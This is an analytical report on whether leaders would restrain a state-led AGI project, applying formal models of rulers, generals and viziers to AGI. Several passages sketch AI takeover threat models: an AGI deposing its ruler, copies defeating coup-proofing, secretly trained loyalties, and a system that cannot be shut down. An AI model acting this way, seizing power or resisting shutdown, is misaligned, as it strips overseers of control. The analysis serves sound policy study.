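# Would political leaders restrain a state-led AGI project, and what would that mean for the AI race?

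## The claim that rulers would not build an AI stronger than themselves

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Much writing on AI policy assumes that governments, especially those of the United States and China, want to reach AGI first. A minority of writers doubt this, reasoning that a ruler who cares most about staying in power would not build something that could take that power away. They usually have the Chinese Communist Party in mind, since it has governed China since 1949 without allowing an organised rival. But the reasoning is not specific to China, and the physicist Max Tegmark has applied it to both the US and Chinese governments.

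The claim concerns state-led projects, meaning AGI efforts that a government runs, or directs closely enough to start, steer or stop. A laboratory inside a defence ministry is one example. A private company that obeys censorship rules but otherwise chooses its own research does not count, though it would if officials began to set its goals or decide when it may train its next model. A government can therefore decline to lead an AGI project while companies on its territory continue theirs.

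An AI race exists when states or companies work on AI faster, or with less care, than they otherwise would, because each expects to lose something if another gets there first. Two countries that both build quickly for commercial reasons are not racing. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects to the race metaphor because it implies a finish line, a winner and a loser. The finish line would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist the state that holds it. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes a belief in Washington that AGI confers such an advantage permanently. According to *China won't win the AI race*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, hardly anyone has examined the idea properly.

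Racing to build AGI may be dangerous no matter who wins. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Miles Brundage warns that haste is already causing developers to cut corners and could lead to accidents, misuse or war. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, argues that most of the danger lies in the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to misjudge one another.

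The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are general-purpose models that write software, reason through technical problems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. People disagree over whether any of them already counts as AGI, but none is a superintelligence as defined above. Chinese developers are close enough to the front that their government's wishes matter. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race*, from a security-studies centre at a Beijing university, points to Kimi K3, a model from the start-up Moonshot AI, and reports a growing perception that China now ranks among the leading AI powers. A Chinese state university has reasons to favour that description, but outsiders can download the model and test it themselves.

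### Five premises

The claim, called the restraint argument here, is that leaders who fear for their own power would refuse to build AGI, cap it or slow it down. People usually state it in a single sentence, which makes it hard to test. The full argument needs five premises.

1. Leaders put regime survival, their own continued hold on power, ahead of every other aim.
2. AGI would endanger that hold.
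3. Leaders see the danger while they can still act on it.
4. They are able to stop the work.
5. Fear that a rival will build AGI does not override all this.

In China's case, the claim that leaders put regime survival first is probably the easiest to support. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces the Party's outlook to the Soviet collapse and to 1989, when the Party came close to losing power. Its leaders concluded that they had to detect grievances early. The Party calls this work *shehui guanli*, "managing society", a term that rests on the view that society tends towards chaos unless someone regulates it. Still, a leader might care more about national greatness or his place in history than about staying in office, and so could choose to build AGI even if he understood the danger.

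The second premise needs a mechanism, usually loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the will of those in charge of it in a way they cannot reverse. A system could also obey the wrong person, such as an ambitious general. Those who deny the premise expect the AGI to obey the leadership, and an obedient AGI would be a better instrument of rule than any government has had. Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics* attributes roughly this hope to the Party, which it says wants AI that shares the Party's ideology and strengthens its hold on power. If that hope is sound, a leadership obsessed with survival has more reason than other governments to want AGI.

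Leaders could also be in danger without knowing it. Each new model looks like an improved version of the last, and the officials who report on a programme often owe their careers to it. Leaders may also have little time to react if AI systems begin doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. *The AGI Race Between the US and China Doesn’t Exist*, a 2023 LessWrong essay, assumed that Chinese officials would recognise an uncontrollable model and block it. A commenter asked why anyone who believes this should worry about an AI catastrophe, since the usual fear is that people will deploy a system whose aims differ from theirs. The objection is fair but limited, because one government may notice a danger that another misses.

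A government can by definition stop a state-led project, but whether it can stop companies from doing the same work is less certain. The 2023 essay cites Jack Ma, the Alibaba founder who temporarily disappeared from view in 2020, as a warning to any Chinese executive who might challenge the Party. One reply noted that the founders of equally large firms came to no harm, and that Ma had just criticised the government's regulators in a speech. On either reading, the leadership can humble a company, but this does not show that it can keep the same work from restarting elsewhere. Another commenter pointed out that Chinese firms can rent data centres abroad.

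A leader may accept that AGI threatens him, see the threat in time, have the means to stop the project, and still go ahead because he fears a foreign AGI more. If the foreign state would gain a decisive strategic advantage, it could dictate terms to him or remove him, so holding back would endanger his regime too. The desire to survive then gives him reasons both to stop and to continue. An observer may know that a leadership is obsessed with survival, but cannot tell from this alone which reason is stronger.

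The conclusion doesn't follow if any one of the five premises is false. The leader might fear such an AI but rank something above that fear, have no cause for fear, learn of the cause too late, be unable to act on it, or fear something else more. The argument is more fragile than it sounds because the probabilities of the premises multiply. For illustration, someone who thinks each premise 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should put about 33 per cent on all five together (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 90 per cent each, the figure is about 59 per cent.

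However, a low figure would not show that the state will build AGI, because it may lack the chips, money or people. Outside observers can easily mistake this incapacity for restraint. A country that holds back because it lacks chips will go ahead when it gets them, whereas leaders who hold back out of fear may become more careful as AGI gets closer.

### Refusal, delay, or an obedient version

Even if all five premises hold, it is unclear whether they show that the state would never build AGI, would build it later or more slowly than it could, or would build only a version it believes is obedient. Writers on both sides switch between these conclusions, and a rival who acts on the wrong one could make a serious mistake.

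People commonly take the restraint argument to mean that rulers would refuse to build AGI at all, and refusal would change a rival's position the most. If the Chinese government would never build AGI and would stop its companies from building it, an American pause would give China no advantage, though the United States would still have to consider other countries. Refusal is also the hardest conclusion to defend, because the current leaders' successors would have to refuse too, when AGI may be much cheaper to build.

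A state can use a rival's delay only to the extent that it knows how long the delay will last. Suppose one state is a year ahead and caution delays the other by two more years. The leader could spend almost three years on safety work and still arrive first, but it would lose its lead if it paused indefinitely. General evidence that a foreign government is cautious doesn't show how long it will delay. If the leader plans for a two-year delay and the delay lasts only three months, the leader could be overtaken.

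A rival should be least reassured when a state's leaders want a powerful AI that they believe will obey them, because the state is still building it, and may be building fast. If the leaders are right, they gain a powerful and loyal system, and perhaps a decisive strategic advantage, which is the outcome that advocates of racing most want to prevent. If they are wrong, they lose control of it, and the harm could spread beyond their borders. The rival gains some relief if trying to make the system obedient slows the project or makes the finished system weaker. The size of that effect is partly a technical question, and leaders can misjudge it.

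### Where the claim came from

An early version of this claim appeared in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. In *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, Craig Addison, a news editor at the paper, argued that winning the AI race could ruin the Chinese Communist Party. His article dates from 2018, because it places the removal of a chatbot in the previous year, and Darrow (2017) reported that removal in *Uh Oh* at the start of August 2017. Tencent, the Chinese social media company, had taken two bots offline. One, made by Microsoft, had said that its China dream was to go to America, and the other had answered no when asked whether it loved the Communist Party.

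Addison reasoned that a party that cannot tolerate such a remark would have far more trouble with a superintelligence. He added that Chinese censors routinely ban supernatural stories, which he thought was because they suggest forces beyond the Party's control. This is weak evidence for what leaders would do about AGI, because the state lost almost nothing by giving up a chatbot, and a system that promised military superiority would be harder to give up.

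The column does not conclude that China will hold back, which is odd given its later use. With the Americans, Russians and others in the same contest, Addison wrote, Beijing "must compete to win", even if it unleashes something it cannot control. He accepted that AGI endangers the Party but rejected the fifth premise outright. He also described the obedient version, which he called a "god-slave". In this scenario, the first state to build a superintelligence keeps it locked up for fear of losing control, which he thought a totalitarian government was more likely to do than a company such as Google. He doubted that the confinement would work. If it did, he thought, it would limit what the system could do against other countries' superintelligences, and China would lose its lead to the runner-up.

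Others read the same period differently. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, defeated the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. Less than two months later China's central government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Addison suspected that fear of losing to the Americans motivated the plan. Arthur Herman, writing for the Hudson Institute in Washington, holds that the leadership saw in AI "something to seize", and either motive would lead it to build AI.

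The restraint argument reappeared later on internet forums, where people who proposed slowing AI research kept hearing that if the West did not build AGI, China would. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called DMMF remarked that nobody seemed to challenge this claim and gave three reasons to doubt it: China's trouble obtaining advanced chips, its weak record in cutting-edge research, and the problems that powerful AI might cause for the Chinese Communist Party. Only the third is a reason to expect restraint, since the first two concern China's ability to build AGI.

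The replies to DMMF addressed different premises of the argument. One commenter thought China's leaders already worried about global catastrophes, and cited Xi Jinping's phrase about a community of common destiny and films in which China saves the world. Another, who had spent almost a decade in the country, saw no special concern of this kind. He wrote that the government gave up nothing by talking about safe AGI while it was nowhere near deploying anything significant. A third asked why leaders would feel threatened by an AGI they controlled, when AI already helps them keep order at home, and added that a country that thinks it is running out of time may take greater risks. A fourth asked what period everyone had in mind, since China would very likely not build AGI within a year and probably would within a century. The thread contains very little evidence about what Chinese leaders think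 of AGI, and is most useful for identifying the questions that such evidence would help answer.

*The AGI Race Between the US and China Doesn't Exist* also predicted that Chinese large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, would stay weak, or that a strong one would cause a scandal and the government would shut it down. Its reason was that nobody could stop such a model from sometimes saying forbidden things. By early 2025 this prediction looked wrong. That year DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) places at the global frontier. China's leaders responded by inviting AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings and urging local governments to deploy AI faster. So the leadership will accept some risk of embarrassment in return for capability. It might still restrain a system able to displace it, since a chatbot that mentions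 the Tiananmen Square massacre is a problem for censors but does not threaten to replace the leadership.

The slogan also describes a world in which the West has already stopped, a point mostly overlooked in the forum disputes. In that world China's leaders would have less to fear from a foreign AGI, so the fifth premise should be easier to satisfy. But they would also have a better chance of building AGI first, and one critic of the 2023 essay expected them to answer "thanks, we'll go ahead without you". Which effect is larger depends on whether fear of the rival or hope of winning drives them. The slogan bears less directly on a pause that both sides join, which is what most people who discuss a pause want, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

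This report starts with a simple model of a ruler's choice, then covers what he has to fear and to gain from AGI, and checks the model against earlier rulers who faced threatening technologies. It then examines what China's leaders say and, because professing restraint is easy, what the state and its companies do. The next part applies the same test to the United States and other governments. The report then uses the resulting estimate to analyze a rival's decision whether to race, and considers how beliefs about foreign leaders affect the race and what agreements shared fears might support.

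## How to model a ruler's choice

No ruler has had to decide whether to build AGI, but economists and political scientists have long studied rulers with similar problems. Some had to choose whether to allow a technology that would enrich the country but make them easier to remove. Others needed a capable general or chief minister who might take their place. Researchers have turned both problems into formal models, which set out who acts, what each person wants and what follows. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), a co-author of one such model calls it a "toy model", like the ones that high-school physics courses use for the atom. Such a model gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. The same caution applies to everything below.

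### Blocking a useful innovation

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) explains why a government might reject a technology that would raise output and therefore tax revenue. It attributes this to the political replacement effect, a ruler's motive to block an innovation because it makes him easier to replace. Nobody can pay him to accept the innovation, because no one can credibly promise to compensate him after he has lost power.

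The model has a ruler, citizens and an unlimited supply of potential rulers. Everyone wants as much income as possible over time, and a ruler who loses office gets nothing from then on. In each period, the ruler decides whether to adopt a new technology, which multiplies output by a factor α greater than 1. The cost of replacing him is then set at random, and the citizens decide whether to do it. If they replace him, the new ruler makes his own decision about the technology, and he always adopts it because he can't be replaced until the next period.

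Two more numbers describe the ruler's position. The first, µ, measures how entrenched he is. The second, γ, is at least 1 and measures how much stronger his advantage over challengers is if he leaves the technology alone. A ruler who adopts stays in office with probability ½ + µ. One who blocks stays with probability ½ + γµ − (α − 1), where the last term appears because citizens know that a successor would bring in the technology. (Neither probability can fall below 0 or rise above 1.) Since the ruler also wants a larger economy to tax, he blocks when

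½ + γµ − (α − 1) > α(½ + µ).

Suppose a technology raises output by 10 per cent (α = 1.1) and γ is 1.8. A moderately entrenched ruler, with µ = 0.3, survives with probability 0.94 if he blocks it and 0.80 if he adopts it, so he blocks, because 0.94 is more than 1.1 × 0.80 = 0.88. A weak ruler, with µ = 0.05, survives with probability 0.49 if he blocks and 0.55 if he adopts, so he adopts. A fully secure ruler, with µ = 0.5, survives either way and adopts for the extra output, so only the moderately entrenched ruler blocks. People who make the restraint argument usually reason from how much a leadership fears for its power, but in this model they would also need to know how secure the leadership is.

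Acemoglu and Robinson then add a benefit of office, R, that does not grow with the technology. Their main example is income from feudal estates, though R can include benefits other than money. The larger R is, the more likely the ruler is to block. Without R, no ruler would block a technology that doubles output, because he keeps at least an even chance of survival by adopting, and an even chance of twice the income is worth as much as the old income for certain. AGI might well more than double output, so there is room for restraint only if leaders value office mainly for things that growth does not increase. A ruler who cares only about survival ignores output and compares his chances of staying in power if he adopts and if he blocks.

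A foreign threat, by contrast, makes adoption more attractive. Suppose the moderately entrenched ruler faces a 20 per cent chance of a successful invasion if he blocks, and a 12 per cent chance if he adopts, because a more productive country is harder to conquer. Blocking is now worth 0.94 × 0.80 ≈ 0.75 and adopting 0.88 × 0.88 ≈ 0.77, so he adopts. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why several nineteenth-century governments dropped their opposition to industry after a military shock, though they call their reading of the history speculative.

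AGI could weaken a ruler in each of the ways they describe. It might enrich people who then compete with him for power, such as the heads of AI companies. It might change which groups are dangerous, forcing him to spread his security forces thinly. He may also be less suited to the new conditions than to those under which he came to power. But in the model, the technology itself never competes for power. A secure ruler adopts it because no human challenger can remove him, and that security may not protect him against an AGI system he has built. Even a very entrenched leadership could therefore have reason to block AGI.

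In the model, a ruler can block the technology only while he holds office, because the newcomer who replaces him adopts it. The model doesn't include orderly successions, in which an heir might inherit the old ruler's allies and his reasons for blocking.

### Arming a guardian

Rulers who need protection face the guardianship dilemma, because a force strong enough to protect a ruler may also be strong enough to depose him. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) cites a count in which coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. McMahon and Slantchev think the usual statement of the dilemma overlooks that a general who seizes power must then face the enemy he was hired to fight.

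In their model a ruler chooses a general, deciding how competent he should be, how privileged a social group he should come from and what resources to give him. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup. Whoever is left in charge has to face a threat from outside the government, either foreign or domestic. Let *b* be what the general gets from the existing order, as a share of what he would get by ruling, and *c* the cost to him of attempting a coup. Write *p* for his chance of winning the coup and *q* for his chance of beating the outside threat. Loyalty is worth *bq* to him and a coup is worth *pq* − *c*, so he stays loyal if

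*q*(*p* − *b*) ≤ *c*.

A stronger enemy lowers *q*, which makes loyalty more likely. McMahon and Slantchev illustrate their results with *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.30. Suppose the general's army is four times as strong as the ruler's own guards, so that a coup succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If the outside enemy is as strong as the army, the general beats it half the time. Loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup 0.10, so he stays loyal. If the enemy is only a quarter as strong as the army, he beats it 80 per cent of the time. Loyalty is worth 0.20 and a coup 0.34, so he rebels.

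A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can avoid a coup by limiting the general's resources, though he may leave the country poorly defended. In the model, coups happen when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the enemy gives the general a larger army than the war requires. If he underestimates the enemy, he is safe from the general but exposed to invasion.

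AGI resembles the general in some ways, in that a leadership would want it partly because of a rival and would fear the same abilities that make it useful. The general's resources correspond to computing power, network access and control of weapons. On this model, the ruler would probably cap the system and loosen the cap as the outside threat grows. The model gives little reason to expect a ruler to refuse AGI outright, since in it a ruler facing a serious threat always hires a general.

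The general stays loyal because a coup would harm him, because he already does well under the regime, and because he would have to face the enemy himself. However, probably none of these reasons applies to AGI. As *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out, AI agents can relocate and multiply, no state can meaningfully try or jail them, and they lack the honour and commitment that strong states rely on. Suppose a coup would do the agent no harm, so *c* = 0. The condition becomes *p* ≤ *b*, which no longer depends on the outside threat. If *b* is 0.25, the ruler can safely give the agent at most a third of the strength of his guards. If *b* is also zero, because pay and rank mean nothing to the agent, no amount is safe.

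This result depends on McMahon and Slantchev's explicit assumption that every general is a would-be ruler. That is reasonable for ambitious officers but may be false of an AI system. The model cannot show whether developers can build an AGI that does not want power, but if they can, the ruler does not need to reward it for staying loyal.

Even a human general may not need to face the enemy. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that a military can also betray a ruler by standing aside while an uprising removes him. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the old one. An AGI that the next government would keep running might have even less reason, if it cared whether it survived.

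Copying also makes an AGI harder for a ruler to guard against. Coup-proofing, or arranging the state so that no subordinate can seize it, often works by setting one armed force to watch another, and human plotters also have to worry that their fellow plotters will back out. Copies of one AI system may share the same aims and faults, so using one copy to watch another could give much less protection. The system may also be hard to dismiss. A ruler can arrest a general, but to shut down an AGI he must reach every copy, and by then his ministries and army may depend on it.

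### Loyalty against competence

A ruler could also protect himself by choosing a less able agent. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models this loyalty-competence trade-off. In the model, a ruler hires a chief minister, the vizier, to help him against an enemy. A competent vizier is better at judging how strong the enemy is, and therefore when betrayal would benefit him, so he needs a larger reward to stay loyal. The ruler therefore settles for someone less able, but not for a fool, who would waste resources because he couldn't tell a weak enemy from a strong one. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) addresses the same question by looking at what else a subordinate could do if he left the dictator's service.

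McMahon and Slantchev reject the trade-off. They object that the vizier's competence, as Egorov and Sonin define it, has nothing to do with his ability to defeat the enemy. In their model, the ruler always hires the most able general available and controls him by limiting his resources, because resources cost money and talent does not. As evidence, they traced the careers of the 27 men other than Saddam Hussein who held senior posts in the Iraqi military at the end of the Iran–Iraq War. At least 19 kept their posts or were promoted in the next few years, although the war was over and a ruler afraid of competent officers could have purged them. McMahon and Slantchev call this evidence only suggestive, and it comes from one country and one war.

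The disagreement affects where an observer should look for caution. If Egorov and Sonin are right, a fearful government would train a less capable AI system than it could. If McMahon and Slantchev are right, it would train the most capable system it could and limit the computing power and access that the system gets when deployed. Limits on deployment would reassure a rival much less, because the government could lift them quickly.

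In both models the ruler hires an agent. In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach previews a later model, written with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the ruler may decide not to hire one. The agent can also seize power and become the ruler, and then he has to worry about agents of his own. Standard theories of supervisors and subordinates, by contrast, take for granted who is in charge, as Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025) observe in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*.

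Gehlbach describes three patterns and names each after a historical figure. Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular right-hand man. Stalin had Molotov, who was of middling ability. Kemal Atatürk was able to rely on the highly capable İsmet İnönü because he was highly capable himself. A ruler is likely to end up like Amin when he is too incompetent to be confident of winning a contest for power, or when the rewards of office are so large that any agent would want to seize them.

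Of these models, this one comes closest to the restraint argument. A superintelligence is by definition far more capable than any ruler, and control of a state that has one would be an enormous prize. In the model, both conditions make a ruler more likely to go without such an agent. But the ruler keeps an agent loyal by sharing the rewards of office, and goes without one when the share required is too large. The reasoning therefore applies to AGI only if the AGI wants something the ruler has.

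Loyalty might also come from training instead of payment. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers today, and warns that AI systems loyal to just one person could replace them. A ruler with such systems would no longer face the loyalty-competence trade-off. He would still have to worry that someone else had trained secret loyalties into them, which Forethought warns are hard to detect. *Algorithmic A-Legality* holds that machine loyalty would be only a simulation, not loyalty in human terms. A simulation would be enough for a ruler if it held up in every situation, including untested ones, so he needs to know how reliable it is.

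### A worked example

A single comparison captures much of what these models imply for AGI. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a ruler cares only about staying in power. His chance of doing so is 0.90 if nobody has AGI, 0.50 if only the rival has it, and 0.70 if he builds it, whether or not the rival does too. Let *x* be the chance that the rival builds AGI.

If the ruler refuses, his chance of survival is 0.90(1 − *x*) + 0.50*x*, which simplifies to 0.90 − 0.40*x*. If he builds, it is 0.70. The two are equal when *x* is 0.50, so he builds once he thinks the rival is more likely than not to build. If his engineers persuade him that AGI is easier to control than he had thought, raising his chance of survival from building to 0.85, he builds once *x* exceeds 0.125, even though neither his fear of losing power nor the rival has changed.

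In general, he builds when

*x* × (survival if nobody has AGI − survival if only the rival has it) > survival if nobody has AGI − survival if he builds.

The left side is the perceived outside threat, which combines how likely the rival is to build AGI with how much that would harm the ruler. The right side is the risk he takes on by building, which shrinks as perceived controllability rises. Acemoglu and Robinson's external threat belongs on the left, and their political replacement effect on the right. The table gives the value of *x* above which he builds, for several beliefs about each, with his chance of survival if nobody has AGI fixed at 0.90.

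| Survival if only the rival has AGI | Building gives 0.55 | Building gives 0.70 | Building gives 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 0.80 | never | never | 0.50 |

All nine of these rulers put survival above everything else, yet one would build AGI if he saw a 7 per cent chance that his rival would, and two would not build it even if they were certain that their rival would. Those two believe that their own AGI is more dangerous to them than a foreign one. The strongest version of the restraint argument, in which a state refuses to build AGI no matter what its rivals do, requires that belief. This is a strong assumption, because the ruler has to fear a system he supervises more than one an adversary supervises.

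Both quantities are perceptions, so good news about controlling AI could make a cautious government less cautious, while a serious accident could do the opposite.

Some of the example's simplifications affect the result. Building may protect him less if the rival builds too. If his chance of survival is then 0.60 instead of 0.70, he waits unless *x* exceeds about 0.67. He might also be able to wait and start only when he sees the rival start. If he would survive such a late start with probability 0.65, waiting gives him 0.90 − 0.25*x*, which is better than building at once unless *x* exceeds 0.80. A ruler who trusts his spies and thinks he can catch up quickly therefore has a good reason to delay, but only until the rival starts. The example also treats *x* as fixed, although the rival may react to what he does.

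The two quantities are also linked. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a stronger enemy gives the general a reason to stay loyal, so an outside threat makes the general safer to arm. An outside threat could easily make AGI more dangerous to build, because a government in a hurry has less time to test the system. The ruler would then have more reason to build AGI and a worse chance of keeping control of it.

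### Several rulers, poor information and short horizons

The example has one ruler who knows his own odds. The World (2022) distinguishes autocrats whom the heads of powerful institutions can check from those who have outmanoeuvred everyone else. The two types may look the same from outside, though The World reports that three political scientists argue the difference shows in some kinds of risk-taking. Governments can also move from one type to the other. *When Do Dictators Go It Alone?* proposes that autocrats concentrate power when the elites left over from the previous leadership fail to exercise oversight. It tests this idea on China and three other countries, and on a dataset of 60 authoritarian transitions.

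The difference matters more for AGI than for most technologies because an obedient AGI could make the leader who controls it safer while making the people around him unnecessary, and so easier to discard. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) observes that a government cannot antagonise its security forces too much, since they can overthrow it, let others overthrow it or refuse its orders, and that automation would weaken these checks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that a traditional coup needs many conspirators, whereas a small group with highly advanced AI might carry one out alone.

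If the rival in the example builds AGI with probability 0.30, refusing to build gives everyone in the leadership a 0.78 chance of keeping his place. The leader thinks building would raise his own chance to 0.85, so he wants to go ahead. A minister who expects the AGI to obey only the leader might put his own chance at 0.60 if it is built, and oppose the project. If ministers can veto it, this leadership will be more restrained than a lone ruler would be. But a minister or general who expects to control the system himself has a motive to build it before his colleagues do, so a divided leadership could then move faster than a united one.

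The ministers may also be divided. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) extends a well-known model of how leaders keep supporters by considering how unsure members of the inner circle are about their own places, both under the current ruler and after a coup. One corollary is that members sometimes have an incentive to permit purges or destabilise their own ranks. Some ministers might therefore accept an AGI that threatens the group if they expect it to be used against someone else first.

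Getting accurate information is a separate problem for the ruler in the example, who depends on his intelligence services to judge the rival and on his engineers to judge whether AGI can be controlled. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examines Ronald Wintrobe's claim that repression leaves an autocrat less secure by reducing what he knows about discontent. An engineer who is afraid to report a fault creates the same kind of gap in a ruler's knowledge. China may suffer less from this than the stereotype of a dictatorship suggests. *China* (Yang, 2024) argues that its government uses economic incentives, bureaucracy and technology to stay well informed, though Yang thinks it might revert to the older pattern as growth slows. Those methods help when somebody knows the answer, but even an honest engineer may not know whether AGI will stay under control.

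Suppose the true chance that the rival builds AGI is 0.30, and the ruler's true chance of survival is 0.70 if he builds and 0.78 if he refuses. He should refuse. But the head of the AGI programme, who wants a larger budget, tells him that the rival's chance of building is 0.60 and that his own chance of survival if he builds is 0.85. The ruler now believes that refusing would give him only a 0.66 chance of survival, so he builds, which lowers his actual chance by 0.08. A security ministry that exaggerated the danger of AI could instead lead him to refuse when he should build. McMahon and Slantchev find that overestimating the outside threat is the more dangerous error for a ruler, because it leads him to arm an agent who then has little reason to stay loyal.

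A short horizon can make a ruler more or less willing to build, depending on which danger he expects first. Suppose an ageing leader cares only about the next five years. He thinks his probability of surviving them is 0.88 if he builds, 0.80 if only the rival does, and 0.90, as before, if nobody has AGI. He builds once *x* exceeds 0.20, so he is readier to build than the ruler in the original example, because most of the danger from his own system would come after his time. If the first two figures were swapped, because his own project would cause immediate turmoil while the foreign threat was distant, he would never build.

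A short-sighted ruler may also forget that the agent will still be there after the threat has gone. McMahon and Slantchev's game ends once someone has faced the enemy, but they point out that in reality the ruler is then left with a powerful army and no enemy to keep it loyal. They suggest some rulers may prefer a lasting rivalry for this reason. A leader who built AGI to meet a foreign threat would have the same problem if the threat faded, and he might not be able to shut the system down.

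## What a ruler has to fear and to gain from AGI

The worked example above used a single probability that a ruler who builds AGI stays in power. That probability reflects several dangers. The system might act against him, someone who commands it might turn it on him, or its spread through the country might make his subjects harder to govern. Each danger comes from something that also makes AGI valuable to him.

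### A system that nobody can control

Max Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called on laboratories to pause the development of advanced AI. In a CNBC interview reprinted in Newsio's *China's AI balancing act*, he described the contest between the United States and China as a "hopium war", driven by both sides' delusional hope that they can control AGI. He said the Chinese government would have reason not to build AGI even if the United States did not exist, because it wants to stay in control.

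Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from what he calls a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively once either crosses the finish line. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because researchers are closer to building AGI than to working out how to control it. He compares training language models not to say harmful things to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with long-term memory, databases and other tools, and he considers research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive. When a commenter sketched a plan for making AGI safe, Tegmark answered that it contained no proofs and no numerical bound on the risk, although regulators demand such bounds for aircraft and nuclear reactors.

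If he is right, a ruler gains nothing by building first. Let *c* be the chance that whoever builds AGI keeps control of it, and let *x*, as before, be the chance that the rival builds. Suppose a ruler stays in power with probability 0.90 if nobody has AGI, 0.95 if he has one under control, 0.40 if his rival has one under control, and 0.05 if anyone's AGI escapes control. (These numbers are invented too, and they again ignore what changes if both build.) Building gives him 0.05 + 0.90*c*. Refusing gives him 0.90 if the rival refuses as well, and 0.05 + 0.35*c* if the rival builds. He therefore builds when

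*x* > (0.85 − 0.90*c*) / (0.85 − 0.35*c*).

| Chance that the builder keeps control (*c*) | He builds if the rival's chance of building exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | never |
| 0.2 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 |

If control is impossible, refusing to build AGI is never worse for a ruler than building it, whatever his rival does. A ruler who thinks control is 80 per cent likely to work will build if he sees at least a 23 per cent chance that his rival will. The decision depends on how likely the ruler thinks control is to work (*c*), so Tegmark could be right about the technology and still wrong about what Beijing will do.

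Tegmark's evidence about Beijing's estimate is an anecdote. He told CNBC that Elon Musk had described to him a meeting with Chinese officials in early 2023, at which Musk warned that a superintelligence would control China instead of the Communist Party. By this account, some of the officials had not thought about this and reacted strongly, and China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later. The story is second-hand, and CNBC asked Tesla for Musk's response but did not report one. The regulations were also not China's first. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have had to give the government details of their algorithms since 2022. It also quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who says that China's rules concentrate on information control and data protection, whereas a Californian law requires companies to plan for AI that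 exceeds human control. If fear of a superintelligence had produced the Chinese rules, they would probably cover it more. If the story is accurate, some officials had overlooked the danger until a foreign businessman pointed it out, which gives little reason to expect that the leadership will recognise it in time.

Tegmark accepts part of this. In the discussion under his essay, he wrote that American and Chinese leaders had not yet acted on their self-interest because they had not fully understood the payoffs. He blamed a disinformation campaign like those for tobacco and asbestos. So his argument describes what leaders would do if they understood AGI as he does, which is a good reason to explain the danger to them but a much weaker reason for a rival to count on their restraint.

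A ruler could easily come to believe that his engineers can train a system to obey. The models he sees mostly do what people tell them. In China they also avoid forbidden subjects, which looks like loyalty to anyone who judges a model by its answers. The engineers who would have to correct him have a reason not to, because they want to keep their programme. This belief is more dangerous in a race. The Future of Life Institute warns that a race leaves no opportunity to solve the problem of control and gives each side an incentive to cede decisions to the AI. The true value of *c* may therefore fall during a race while the ruler's estimate does not change.

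Even a ruler who takes the danger seriously has to decide where to stop AI development. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark proposes that governments permit "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. He thinks it can deliver almost everything people currently want from AI. If so, a ruler who refuses AGI gives up little, and the argument for restraint is much easier to accept. But when one commenter asked where o1-preview, then OpenAI's new model, would fit, nobody could easily say. Another pointed out that people could use a controllable assistant to help build an uncontrollable system. Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would ban unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones. A government would then have to draw the line again for every new model.

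Restraint is harder when AGI is developed in small steps. Suppose each upgrade carries a 2 per cent chance of a disastrous loss of control. After 20 upgrades, the total risk is about 33 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰). A ruler who would never accept a one-in-three chance of losing everything might still approve all 20, because each time his officials ask him only about the next 2 per cent, and the previous upgrades have gone well.

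A ruler also has to consider what his enemies could do with a controlled AGI. Tegmark's essay quotes a strategy from Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in powerful AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and deny adversaries chips. The adversaries would eventually find it better to "give up competing with democracies". Amodei intends the plan to spread democracy, but a Chinese leader could reasonably read it as describing how his government might lose its independence. That could make him less confident of his own survival if only the United States has AGI.

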